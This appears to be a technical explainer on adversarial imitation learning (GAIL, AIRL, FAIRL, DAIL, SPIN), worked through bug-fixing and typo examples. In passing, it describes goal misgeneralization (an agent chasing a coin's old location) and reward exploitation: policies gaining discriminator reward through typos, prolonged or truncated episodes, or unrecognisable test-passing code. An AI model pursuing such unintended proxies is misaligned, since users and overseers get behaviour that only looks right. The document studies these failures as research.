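# What an AI learns when it is rewarded for being indistinguishable from human data

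## How an AI is trained to look human, and what its objective could mean

Adversarial imitation learning trains an AI system to behave the way people do without writing down a goal for it. It uses records of human behaviour and two models. One model produces behaviour, which may be text, computer code or the movements of a robot. The other is a classifier that learns to tell this output from the human records. Training rewards the first model to the extent that the classifier rates its output as human. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots in the 2010s, and several groups now apply it to language models. People usually have reasons for what they do, and records of their behaviour carry traces of those reasons, but the classifier only compares the model's output with the records. It is therefore not obvious whether a system trained this way acquires human goals or only learns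 to produce behaviour that looks human.

A recent case involves fixing bugs. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, took 22,000 faulty Python programs from programming competitions, each with the repair that a person had written for it. Their language model reads the problem and the faulty program and writes a repaired version. A classifier then reads all three and estimates how likely it is that a person wrote the repair. In the simplest variant that Damani and colleagues ran, this estimate is the entire reward. A repair that the classifier rates 90% likely to be human earns 0.9, and one that it rates 10% likely earns 0.1. (Their main method also runs unit tests, which are automatic checks of a program's output, and pays nothing for a repair that fails them.)

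Most of the field's terms can be defined using this example. The model that writes the repairs is the *policy*, a rule for choosing what to do in each situation, which here means what to write next. The human repairs are the *demonstrations*. The classifier is the *discriminator*, and D is its estimated probability that a sample is a demonstration. A *reward* is a number that scores what the policy did. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy tries things without being shown a right answer, and an algorithm adjusts it so that whatever earned more reward becomes more probable.

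Training alternates between the two models. The policy writes a batch of repairs, and the discriminator trains on these and human repairs, all labelled by origin. Its scores on the policy's repairs then serve as the reward for a round of reinforcement learning, and the cycle repeats with the slightly changed policy. Retraining the discriminator each time matters because the differences between the policy's repairs and human ones change. Suppose the policy tends to rewrite whole functions where a person would change one line. The discriminator soon learns to give such repairs a lower D, and reinforcement learning makes them rarer. In the next round, the discriminator has to learn a subtler difference to tell the two sources apart.

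This training loop never runs the repaired program. Working code increases the reward only if the discriminator has learned to treat broken code as a sign that a machine wrote the repair. It could learn this if the human repairs work more often than the policy's do, but the size of the edit may be a much easier way to tell them apart.

The two-model scheme comes from image generation. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced it and compared the two models to counterfeiters and police. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), Ho and Ermon applied the scheme to behaviour instead of images. Most later versions descend from their method, GAIL.

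### Copying, inferring a reward, and fooling a classifier

Demonstrations have other uses, and the adversarial method is easiest to understand next to its two main rivals.

The simplest method is to copy the demonstrator. Supervised learning trains a model on examples that include the right answer, and here the right answer at each step is whatever the demonstrator did. Given a human repair up to some point, the language model learns to assign high probability to the piece of text the human wrote next. Roboticists call this behavioural cloning, and people who train language models call it supervised fine-tuning. It doesn't require a discriminator, a reward or trial and error.

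Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function is a rule that scores each situation or action, and ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well under a given one. An early formal treatment, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal and describes the reward functions that would make it so. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng had driving in mind, and treated the driver as maximising a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from other cars. Learning what the driver wants then means learning the weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the inferred reward then produces a policy.

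The longer route is attractive because a reward function can be reused in new situations. *Learning from humans*, an introductory article in The Gradient, quotes Ng and Russell, who first set out the inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) problem in this form, calling the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". For example, a preference for staying out of the ditch still applies on a road with different bends, where a recording of someone's steering on the original road would be no use.

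Ho and Ermon objected that many IRL algorithms use too much computation, because they run reinforcement learning again every time they revise their estimate of the reward. They asked why an algorithm should learn a reward function at all if the aim is only to act like the expert. GAIL still alternates between scoring the policy and improving it, but it learns the policy directly. The discriminator's score has to be good enough to guide the next update, but it doesn't have to describe what the expert wanted. Skipping the reward function is most of the reason it is hard to say what such a system has learned.

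The approaches overlap more than their names suggest. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) argues that supervised fine-tuning already learns a reward implicitly, one fragment of text at a time. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) makes a similar argument about self-play fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to prefer the demonstrations over its own earlier outputs.

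### Why copying was not enough

A policy that copies a demonstrator trains only on situations the demonstrator got into. Once it acts for itself, a small mistake can put it in a situation the demonstrator never met. It has no examples to draw on there, so it is more likely to err again and drift further. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a policy that errs with probability ε per step in the demonstrator's situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a task of T steps. One factor of T is there because a longer task has more chances for a first mistake, and the other because that mistake can spoil every step after it. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of a hundred steps, the policy would average a tenth of a mistake per attempt if mistakes didn't affect later steps, but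 ten in the worst case.

Ross and colleagues also saw this problem in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A person drove the demonstration laps, and the policy trained to imitate them kept falling off. Recording more laps did not help, because the laps were all much alike and a person who stays on the track doesn't demonstrate how to return to the middle of it. Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), lets the policy drive, has the expert supply the correct steering for the situations the policy got into, and retrains on everything collected so far. After 15 rounds the kart no longer fell, but the method requires the expert to stay available throughout.

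The T² figure is a worst case, though, and how much it matters depends heavily on the task. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that copying with the logarithmic loss, the usual choice for language models, can keep error from growing with the length of the task. This requires that the total reward at stake stays fixed as the task gets longer, and that the class of candidate policies is not too complex and includes the demonstrator's policy. Robots are a harder case. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that when actions are continuous quantities, such as forces and angles, error can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even in stable systems, where disturbances die out by themselves, if the copy is a smooth, deterministic function of the current state.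 Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this exponential growth.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) reports that the benchmarks Ho and Ermon used for GAIL all belong to an easy regime, which plain copying handles well. Compounding error is still a real reason to want something better than copying, but good scores on those benchmarks are weak evidence that GAIL fixes it. The problem persists in language-model agents, which act over many steps in a row. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) addresses it there, with a teacher policy in the expert's role.

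The adversarial method deals with drift by having the policy act during training, so that it encounters the situations its own mistakes lead to. Those situations are rare in the demonstrations, so the discriminator can classify them as machine-made, and the low reward then pushes the policy back towards situations that are common in the demonstrations. The expert isn't needed after the demonstrations are recorded, but the method takes a great deal of trial and error. Ho and Ermon found that GAIL used about as much interaction with the simulator as it took to train their experts, which were themselves AI policies, on the true reward.

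The other motive is that reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. If the reward for fixing a bug is passing unit tests, a model can earn it by replacing an entire function with correct but unrecognisable code, which Damani and colleagues point out is of little value to a programmer. In driving, Abbeel and Ng found it difficult to specify exactly how the various things a driver cares about should trade off against each other. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives the true objective there as "drive safely and comfortably", which is easy to say but hard to turn into a formula. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) make the case for imitation by noting that showing the behaviour is often easy and cheap. A designer can therefore demonstrate good driving without defining it, but what the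 demonstrations convey depends on what one means by the objective.

### Three things "the objective" can mean

The *training objective* is the quantity that training pushes up. In the simple version of the bug-fixing case, it is the average of D over the policy's repairs. *Alignment via Generalization* points out that a training target consists of both a formula and a set of data. The meaning of "look like the demonstrations" depends on whose repairs are in the collection and on what the discriminator is given. For example, Damani and colleagues remove the policy's written reasoning before passing the repair to the discriminator, so D puts no direct pressure on the reasoning to look human.

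A *recoverable reward* is a reward function that someone can take out of the training run and optimise from scratch in a new setting. GAIL is not designed to provide one. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) built a variant for this purpose, called AIRL. They test a recovered reward by checking whether it still produces good behaviour after the environment has changed.

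The *pursued goal* is whatever the finished system steers towards in situations unlike those it was trained in. The word "goal" need not imply anything like desire. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a model that "behaves as though it is optimizing" an unintended goal, and "goal" here refers to behaviour in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes this from incompetence, since such an agent may still avoid obstacles well while heading for the wrong place.

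A hypothetical driver shows how the three can differ. Suppose a woman records months of driving on one road, where she always slows down at a school that stands beside a large blue billboard. A policy trains against a discriminator until no classifier can distinguish its driving from hers, so the training objective leaves nothing to improve. The policy is then used in another town, where the school has no billboard. If it has learned to slow down for schools, it slows down there, as she would have. If it has learned to slow down for billboards instead, it passes the school at full speed, though it still keeps its lane as skilfully as before. Its record on the first road is the same in both cases. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that two goals can be indistinguishable in behaviour during training and still lead to different behaviour outside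 it.

Researchers could try to resolve this by inferring a reward function from her recordings and optimising it on the new road. But a penalty for speeding past schools explains the recordings as well as a penalty for speeding past blue billboards, so they would need recordings from more varied roads or an assumption about what drivers care about. Even if they then inferred the right reward, they would have learned about the woman without changing the policy already on the road. If that policy had learned to watch for billboards, it would keep doing so until somebody retrained it.

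## How a classifier's verdict becomes a reward

A short calculation shows what the training objective rewards, at least when the discriminator is as good as it can be. The discriminator trains on equal numbers of human and policy samples. Its own score is log D for each human sample and log(1 − D) for each of the policy's (with natural logarithms), so it does best by giving human samples a high D and the policy's samples a low one. The difficulty is that the same sample can come from either source. Suppose people produce some sample with probability p_human and the policy produces it with probability p_policy. That sample then contributes, in proportion,

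p_human × log D + p_policy × log(1 − D)

to the discriminator's average score. The slope of this expression in D is p_human/D − p_policy/(1 − D), which is zero when

D = p_human / (p_human + p_policy).

This result goes back to *Generative Adversarial Networks*. D depends only on how often each source produces the sample, so D is one half for any answer, right or wrong, that the policy gives exactly as often as people do.

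Dividing D by 1 − D leaves p_human/p_policy. This is the *density ratio*, which is how many times likelier the sample is under the demonstrations than under the policy. Taking logarithms gives

log D − log(1 − D) = log(p_human / p_policy).

The left-hand side, called the log-odds, can serve as a reward. It is positive for anything the policy does less often than people do, negative for anything it does more often, and zero for anything both do equally often.

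### An example with typos

Suppose people answer a set of questions correctly and tidily 70% of the time, correctly but with a typo 10% of the time, and wrongly 20% of the time. A model gives these answers 80%, 1% and 19% of the time. With a perfect discriminator, the log-odds rewards are as follows.

| Answer | Human share | Model share | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and tidy | 70% | 80% | 0.47 | −0.13 |
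| Correct with a typo | 10% | 1% | 0.91 | +2.30 |
| Wrong | 20% | 19% | 0.51 | +0.05 |

The model is slightly more accurate than people, with 81% of its answers correct compared with 80% of theirs. It loses reward for tidy correct answers because it gives more of them than people do, and it gains a little for wrong ones. It gains by far the most for typos, because people make ten times as many as it does.

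Reinforcement learning therefore makes typos more common, which shrinks the rewards. If the model's shares move to 75%, 5% and 20%, the retrained discriminator gives a typo a D of 0.67 and a reward of +0.69, and a wrong answer gets a reward of zero. If the model overshoots to typos in 20% of its answers, the reward for a typo drops to −0.69. Training settles at the human shares, where every D is one half and every reward is zero. By then the model makes ten times as many typos as it did at the start and is one percentage point less accurate.

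The model's average reward at the start is 0.80 × (−0.13) + 0.01 × 2.30 + 0.19 × 0.05, or about −0.07. With the sign reversed, this is the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log-ratio over the policy's samples. The forward KL averages over the human samples instead. A *divergence* is zero when two probability distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the average reward can't rise above zero, and it reaches zero only when the model's shares equal the human ones.

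The discriminator stays fixed while the policy updates, but the true divergence changes, both because the policy produces different samples and because the density ratio of each sample shifts. For a small update, the second effect averages out to zero because the policy's probabilities always sum to one, so a small step towards higher reward also lowers the divergence. This does not hold for a large step. Under the fixed rewards in the table, the highest-scoring model would put a typo in every answer, so the discriminator must keep retraining.

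The reverse KL also penalizes omissions only lightly. A model that never made typos but otherwise matched human proportions would have a divergence of only 0.11. It would also be slow to improve, because reinforcement learning can only reward outputs the policy samples. But if the model does something people never do, the divergence is infinite, and a perfect discriminator would impose an unlimited penalty.

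### GAIL and occupancy measures

An answer to a question can count as a single sample, but a robot acts hundreds of times in a row, and each action affects which situations it meets next. Ho and Ermon therefore compare *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy visits each combination of situation and action, with later steps discounted. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, a visit at step 100 counts for 0.37 of a visit at the start. To get a policy's expected total reward, multiply each combination's reward by its occupancy and add up the results. Each occupancy measure belongs to only one policy, so a policy with the same occupancy measure as the demonstrator has copied the demonstrator.

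Ho and Ermon arrived at occupancy matching from inverse reinforcement learning. They asked what policy would result from inferring a reward function from the demonstrations, with no restriction on its form, and then training a policy on it. Their version of inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function under which the demonstrator beats all other policies by the widest margin, after giving those other policies a bonus for acting randomly. They proved that the final policy has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure.

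The reason is a standard idea in optimisation called duality. To find the most random policy that visits every combination as often as the demonstrator does, we can attach a penalty to each combination, raising it where the policy visits too often and lowering it where the policy visits too rarely, until the frequencies match. The final penalties, with their signs reversed, are the reward function that inverse reinforcement learning would have found, so inferring a reward and matching behaviour are in this sense two ways of solving the same problem.

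Exact matching is impractical, though, because a few demonstrations cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of state and action, and the policy would have to avoid all the others just because nobody had recorded them. Ho and Ermon therefore added a penalty, called a regulariser, on the inferred reward function, and showed that each choice of penalty replaces exact matching with a different measure of mismatch. If the reward must be a weighted sum of a few features, as in Abbeel and Ng's work on driving, the policy only has to match the demonstrator's average on those features, so it could match the average speed and still drive very differently.

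Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL) uses a penalty that allows almost any reward function. Under this penalty, the mismatch between imitator and expert is how well the best discriminator can tell their behavior apart. Up to a constant, this equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which adds together each distribution's KL divergence from an even mixture of the two. Unlike the KL divergence from one distribution directly to the other, it is symmetric and always finite.

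The algorithm alternates between the two models as in the bug-fixing case, but it scores single actions instead of whole answers. In each round the policy acts, and the discriminator takes one small training step. Each recorded action then earns −log(1 − D), and its credit is this score plus the discounted scores of everything that follows in the same episode. An action therefore loses credit if it leads to situations that the demonstrator never got into, even if it looked perfectly normal at the time. Finally, the policy shifts towards actions with more credit, with a limit on how far it can move at once, which protects it from noisy scores. (Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, as the probability that a sample came from the policy, so the formulas in their paper look different.)

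On nine simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. Its clearest advantage was on a simulated humanoid, where it matched the demonstrator with every amount of data Ho and Ermon tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60%. On a simple reaching task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

### Other formulas and the divergences behind them

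GAIL's reward differs from the log-odds in the typo example, and the literature contains several more formulas. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) organises them by divergence. It presents a general method, f-MAX, in which the choice of divergence determines the reward formula, and adds a new formula, FAIRL. The table applies the main formulas to the typo example. The last column gives the reward for any answer once the model matches people exactly.

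| Reward | Divergence | Tidy | Typo | Wrong | At an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log D − log(1 − D), as in AIRL | Reverse KL | −0.13 | +2.30 | +0.05 | 0 |
| −log(1 − D), as in GAIL | Jensen-Shannon | +0.63 | +2.40 | +0.72 | +0.69 |
| log D | One without a common name | −0.76 | −0.10 | −0.67 | −0.69 |
| −(ratio) × log(ratio), as in FAIRL | Forward KL | +0.12 | −23.03 | −0.05 | 0 |

AIRL, the variant that Fu and colleagues built to recover a reward function, also gives its discriminator a special structure. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) dispute in *f-IRL* that the complete method minimises the reverse KL. The table's entry holds for the log-odds reward with an ordinary discriminator.

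The first three formulas all rank typos first, wrong answers second and tidy answers last because all three increase with the density ratio. For any formula that does so, including D itself, the reward in the simplest bug-fixing variant, one can construct a divergence that small policy updates will reduce.

Unlike the other rewards, FAIRL penalises the typo heavily, although people make typos far more often than the model does. The model's average reward under FAIRL is −0.147, which is exactly the negative of the forward KL. But the discriminator stays fixed while the policy updates, and against those fixed scores the model gains by giving up typos altogether, which moves it further from people. Ni and colleagues worked out the exact gradient for each divergence. For the forward KL, the density ratio itself takes the place of the reward, so a typo would earn +10. Ghasemipour and colleagues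 noticed the strange shape of their reward and suggested that it makes a policy spread out first and then close in on the demonstrator's behaviour. They also found it harder to tune. In a first sweep of more than 120,000 trained agents, Orsini and colleagues found that FAIRL did much worse than the alternatives. They blamed the very large values it can produce, but the direction in which it pushes the policy may be as much of a problem.

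FAIRL did well in Ghasemipour and colleagues' own experiments, however, and they used it to investigate why adversarial methods beat behavioural cloning. Cloning minimises a forward KL over actions, and only in situations taken from the demonstrations. AIRL uses the reverse KL and also trains the policy to visit the same situations as the demonstrator. Either difference could explain AIRL's advantage. FAIRL was meant to separate them by combining the forward KL with the matching of situations. The researchers trained all three methods on four simulated robots, using demonstrations from trained AI policies. Given four demonstrations of a four-legged "ant", cloning scored 82, AIRL 6,024 and FAIRL 6,607. They concluded that the advantage comes mostly from matching situations.

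The doubts about what FAIRL minimises weaken that inference, but f-IRL, Ni and colleagues' own method, supports the same conclusion. It compares only the situations that the policy and the demonstrator reach, and it starts from the exact gradients. On the robot tasks, though, Ni and colleagues mixed the demonstrator's recordings into the gradient estimate to speed up learning, which biases the estimate until the policy matches the demonstrator. From a single demonstration, the forward-KL version reached between 82% and 94% of the demonstrator's score on four robots, and the reverse-KL version between 63% and 95%. Cloning scored close to zero on all four. So the direction of the KL seems to matter less than whether the policy ends up in the right situations.

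Ghasemipour and colleagues kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration, a common practice that makes imitation harder and may have widened the gap. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) report in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that cloning is competitive with GAIL when the recordings are complete.

### Rewards for staying alive and for giving up

The link between formulas and divergences assumes that all episodes have the same length, or at least the same chance of ending at every step. This isn't true of many tasks, such as walking, where the episode ends when the robot falls, or delivery, where it ends when the parcel arrives. Reinforcement learning maximises the total reward over an episode, so in these tasks the total depends on the number of steps as well as on how human each step looks. The choice of formula then gives the policy unintended incentives.

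Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrate this with a task that has two positions and a goal. The demonstrator moves from the first position to the second and then to the goal, which ends the episode. A policy that turns back once goes from the first position to the second, back to the first, to the second again and then to the goal. Moves from the first position to the second make up half of both routes, so a perfect discriminator gives them a D of one half. The final move makes up half of the demonstrator's route but only a quarter of the policy's, so its D is two thirds. The demonstrator never turns back, so the move back has a D of zero.

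Under GAIL's formula, these moves earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route earns 1.78 in total and the detour 2.44. The detour looks less human and earns less per move on average (0.62 against 0.90 before discounting), but its total is higher because it has twice as many moves and no move can earn a negative reward.

With log D the incentive is reversed. Every step gives a negative reward, so the policy gains by ending the episode quickly, by whatever means. The log-odds can create the same problem, even though they can take either sign. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that early in training the discriminator easily recognises the policy's clumsy behaviour, so nearly all the rewards are negative. The policy may then learn to end episodes early before it has learned anything about the demonstrator.

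These effects can be strong enough to solve a task without any imitation. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant D of one half, so that GAIL's formula gave the same positive reward for every step. Without any demonstrations, the policy reached about a third of the demonstrator's score, more than behavioural cloning achieved with them. On a task where a simulated robot arm had to reach a block quickly, the same formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

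Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, ran similar tests in small grid worlds, where the policy has to reach a goal square or open particular doors. GAIL's formula succeeded in 3% of attempts in an empty room and in none in four harder worlds. A constant penalty for every step, again with no demonstrations, succeeded every time in the empty room, because reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode. In a world where touching lava also ended it, the penalty succeeded 65% of the time. The log-odds did best overall, succeeding in 91% to 100% of attempts. Each rate comes from only 60 attempts with three trained policies, but GAIL's formula failed too consistently for noise to be the explanation.

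Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to add an absorbing state, which the policy enters when an episode ends and never leaves. The discriminator learns to score how human it is to be in that state, so finishing can earn or lose reward like anything else. But the absorbing state is the same however the episode ended. In one of Jena and colleagues' worlds, opening any of four doors ended the episode, but only the red door counted as success. The policy trained with this remedy succeeded 26% of the time, about as often as if it had chosen a door at random.

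Orsini and colleagues measured how much of GAIL's apparent success came from the bias. In their tasks with variable-length episodes, longer episodes were associated with better behaviour. Without absorbing states, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas. Adding absorbing states removed this advantage, so much of the learning had apparently come from the survival bonus rather than the demonstrations.

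The best formula also depended on the demonstrator. With absorbing states, the log-odds worked best when the demonstrations came from AI policies, and −log(1 − D) when they came from people. Orsini and colleagues suspect that −log(1 − D) did better with human demonstrations because the Jensen-Shannon divergence is bounded. Their human demonstrators could stop whenever they considered the task done, but the policy could not, so an exact match may have been impossible. An unbounded penalty for every unmatched situation would then do harm. The evidence on human demonstrations, the case that matters here, is thin because it comes from only two tasks.

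The bug-fixing model doesn't have this bias because its discriminator scores each whole repair once, so a repair doesn't get more reward just for having more steps.

### Searching for a better formula

All these formulas came from mathematicians' divergences, and nothing guarantees that a convenient divergence makes a good training signal. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, searched for a formula by trial instead. They presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The search started from the four formulas in the table. At each round, a language model (GPT-4.1-mini) read pairs of formulas with their results and wrote a new one as a few lines of code. The researchers then trained policies with each new formula on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders, measured how far the resulting behaviour was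 from the demonstrator's, and kept the best. After 200 candidates and about three hours, the winner was

0.5 × sigmoid(x) × (tanh(x) + 1),

where x is the log density ratio and sigmoid(x), for a perfect discriminator, is D. The formula gives rewards between 0 and 1. They call the method that uses it DAIL.

On Space Invaders, DAIL brought behaviour 20% closer to the demonstrator's than GAIL did and improved the game score by 12.5%. It also beat the older formulas on two other simple games and on most measures across five simulated robot tasks, though AIRL had a slightly better median on the robot tasks. Chirra and colleagues attribute the gain to how little DAIL rewards behaviour with a low density ratio. Nearly random behaviour typically has a log-ratio near −2. At that value, GAIL's formula gives a reward of 0.13, almost a fifth of its reward for behaviour that matches the demonstrator,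 while DAIL's gives less than a hundredth of its own matching reward.

The sign of the reward probably also helped DAIL. Its rewards are never negative, and the game episodes varied in length. Chirra and colleagues attribute the poor results of AIRL and log D on the games to episodes ending early. On the robot tasks, where every episode lasted 1,000 steps, DAIL's lead over AIRL was much smaller. The sign can't explain DAIL's lead over GAIL, whose rewards are also never negative. All the demonstrations came from trained AI policies, so we don't know whether the formula suits human data.

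Chirra and colleagues say that their formula doesn't correspond to a valid divergence and so has no guarantees. They may be too modest, because the formula increases with the density ratio everywhere, and the construction mentioned earlier requires only that, given a perfect discriminator and episodes of equal length. In the typo example, the formula would give 0.20 for a tidy answer, 0.90 for one with a typo and 0.27 for a wrong answer. A better formula can make training faster and steadier, but it still steers the model towards human rates of typos and errors.

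### When the match is exact

The reward for an answer depends on the model's current behavior as well as on the answer itself. The same typo earned +2.30 when the original model made it, +0.69 after some training, 0 once the model made typos at the human rate, and −0.69 after it overshot that rate. Only the model's typo rate had changed. Ni and colleagues call such a reward non-stationary and note that once training has converged, it isn't useful for training a new policy from scratch, so researchers discard it.

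GAIL has an optional bonus for randomness. A policy that receives it ends up a little more random than the demonstrator, so the match is inexact and the discriminator's scores stay uneven. Ho and Ermon used the bonus on only one of their nine tasks.

When a policy matches the demonstrations exactly, even the best discriminator assigns a D of one half to everything. If the reward is the log-odds of D, every action then earns zero. Under GAIL's formula, every step earns 0.69 whatever the policy does, so the policy can earn more only by making the episode last longer. Kostrikov and colleagues used a constant discriminator to give exactly that reward to a Hopper robot trained without demonstrations.

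## Using the classifier as a fixed reward

Retraining the discriminator after every policy update takes extra computation and can make training unstable. A shortcut is to train it once, freeze it, and use its scores like any other reward. The scores are then based on how the policy behaved when the discriminator was frozen, even after the policy changes.

In the typo example, a model that maximises only the frozen log-odds puts a typo in every answer. Its average reward rises from −0.07 to +2.30, but its reverse KL divergence from the human answers also rises, from 0.07 to 2.30. A frozen density ratio is highest for the output that people produce most often relative to the original model, which need not be the most common human output or the best one. In this example, tidy correct answers are both the most common and the best, but they earn the lowest reward.

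### A penalty for leaving the starting point

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, a fixed earlier version of the model. The penalty is the KL divergence of the current policy from the reference, multiplied by a weight β. The policy p then maximises its average of

r − β × log(p / p_ref),

where r is the reward for an output and p_ref is the reference policy's probability of producing it. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one output to another can't raise the total, so this expression must have the same value for every output. Solving for p gives p_ref × exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If r is the frozen log-odds, and the discriminator trained against the reference policy's outputs, then r is log(p_human / p_ref) and the solution becomes

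p = p_ref × (p_human / p_ref)^(1/β), again rescaled.

At β = 1, p_ref cancels and the policy is exactly the human distribution. The table shows the results for other values of β, with the original model (80% tidy, 1% typos, 19% wrong) as the reference.

| β | Tidy | Typo | Wrong | Typos with a retrained discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.8% | 3.2% | 20.0% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 3.2% |
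| 0.5 | 33.6% | 54.9% | 11.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 99.3% | 0.2% | 6.4% |

With a frozen discriminator, β therefore determines how far the policy moves from the reference model toward the human data. If β is above 1, the policy stops partway. If β is below 1, it overshoots and exaggerates whatever distinguished people from the reference model.

When the classifier is retrained, however, the density ratio shrinks as the policy approaches the human shares. The same argument then gives a policy proportional to p_human^(1/(1+β)) × p_ref^(β/(1+β)). This is always a compromise between p_human and p_ref, so typos stay between 1% and 10%. Lowering β brings this policy closer to the human shares, whereas with a frozen classifier, lowering β below 1 moves the policy further past them.

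Exaggeration can help. If people differed from the model mainly by being more careful, a low β would produce a model more careful than people. The reward doesn't distinguish good traits from quirks, though. In the typo example, β = 0.5 raises the share of correct answers from 81% to 88.5%, but only because the typos happen to occur in correct answers.

The exact match at β = 1 also depends on using the log-odds as the reward. With log D instead, the same weight would raise the typo rate only from 1% to 1.9%.

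Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, use the formula in reverse, to find a reward that leads to a chosen target policy. That reward is β times the log of the density ratio of the target policy to the starting policy, and the target policy maximises it once the penalty is subtracted. On this basis, they trained a general discriminator on the outputs of many language models to judge whether the same model had written two answers, then fine-tuned it on human rankings. Using the discriminator to reward an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for similarity to a good reference answer raised the model's average score on 20 benchmarks from 47.4% to 56.3%. Because the discriminator was also trained on human rankings, this result doesn't show what imitation alone would have achieved.

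### Picking the best of several samples

A frozen discriminator can also be useful even if the policy is not trained further. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers to the same prompt and the discriminator picks the one with the highest score. Only the ranking matters, so scoring by D, log D or the log-odds gives the same choice.

In the typo example, best-of-16 selection with a perfect discriminator lowers accuracy from 81% to 18%. Among 16 answers from the original model, at least one has a typo 15% of the time, and the discriminator picks it. Otherwise it picks a wrong answer if there is one, because wrong answers have a slightly higher density ratio than tidy ones. The selected answers are therefore 15% typos, 82% wrong and 3% tidy. A real classifier would struggle to detect that people are wrong 20% of the time and the model 19%, but if it did, this small difference would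 be enough to determine which answer is selected. The one safeguard is that best-of-16 can't make any output more than 16 times as common as before.

In *Inverse-RLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) ran an early test of this with language models. They used demonstrations from GPT-4 to train two small models, GPT-2 for harmless answers and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma for helpful ones. They warned that the obvious classifier, which compares the demonstrations with the model's own answers, may learn to recognize which system wrote a text by its choice of verbs or formatting instead of learning what makes an answer good. They expected this problem to be worse after fine-tuning on the demonstrations, because the model's answers are then closer in quality to the demonstrations.

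Their solution was to leave the demonstrations out of the classifier's training data. They first fine-tuned the model on the demonstrations, then trained the classifier to tell the fine-tuned model's answers from those the model gave before fine-tuning. Picking answers with this classifier pushes the model further in the direction fine-tuning had already moved it. This classifier worked better than either of the ones trained directly on the demonstrations. GPT-4 judged the selected answers better than the fine-tuned model's ordinary ones in 67.7% of comparisons on harmlessness and 93.2% on helpfulness. A reward model trained on preference data did about as well. GPT-4 had also written the demonstrations, so it may have favoured answers in its own style.

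*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) tested the more obvious classifier, although its demonstrations also came from an AI. GPT-5.1 wrote separate answers for adults and for children, and the classifier learned to distinguish GPT-5.1's answers from GPT-OSS-20B's. Given one answer from each model, it ranked GPT-5.1's higher 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But the answer it ranked highest among 16 from GPT-OSS-20B beat a randomly chosen one in only 58.2% of comparisons, excluding ties.

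Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 candidates were too alike for selection to help much. Sun and van der Schaar's warning may also apply. Much of what the classifier had learned was probably how to recognise GPT-5.1, since its success rate fell from about 87% to 68% when GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the instructions used for the demonstrations and one without.

### Freezing in rounds

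*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, which repeats the frozen step several times. In each round, the current model answers the prompts from a set of demonstrations. A new copy is then trained to raise the probability of the demonstrations and lower the probability of those answers, both relative to the current model. SPIN scores an answer as a weight λ times the log-ratio of the new copy's probability to the current model's, so it needs no separate classifier.

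Chen and colleagues prove that a round of perfect training gives

p_new = p_old × (p_data / p_old)^(1/λ), rescaled.

This is the penalised solution above, with λ in place of β and the previous round's model as the reference. Once the model matches the data, the ratio is one and further rounds don't change the model, so the data distribution is a fixed point.

The rounds don't necessarily lead there. According to the formula, each round multiplies the remaining differences in log-ratio by 1 − 1/λ. At λ = 1 the differences vanish in one round. At λ = 0.5 they only change sign, so in the typo example the share of typos alternates indefinitely between 1% and 54.9%. Below 0.5 the swings grow. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 in every round but the last, which would make each overshoot nine times as large as the gap it was meant to close. Their model still improved steadily, presumably because two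 passes over the data at a low learning rate stop far short of the perfect training the formula assumes.

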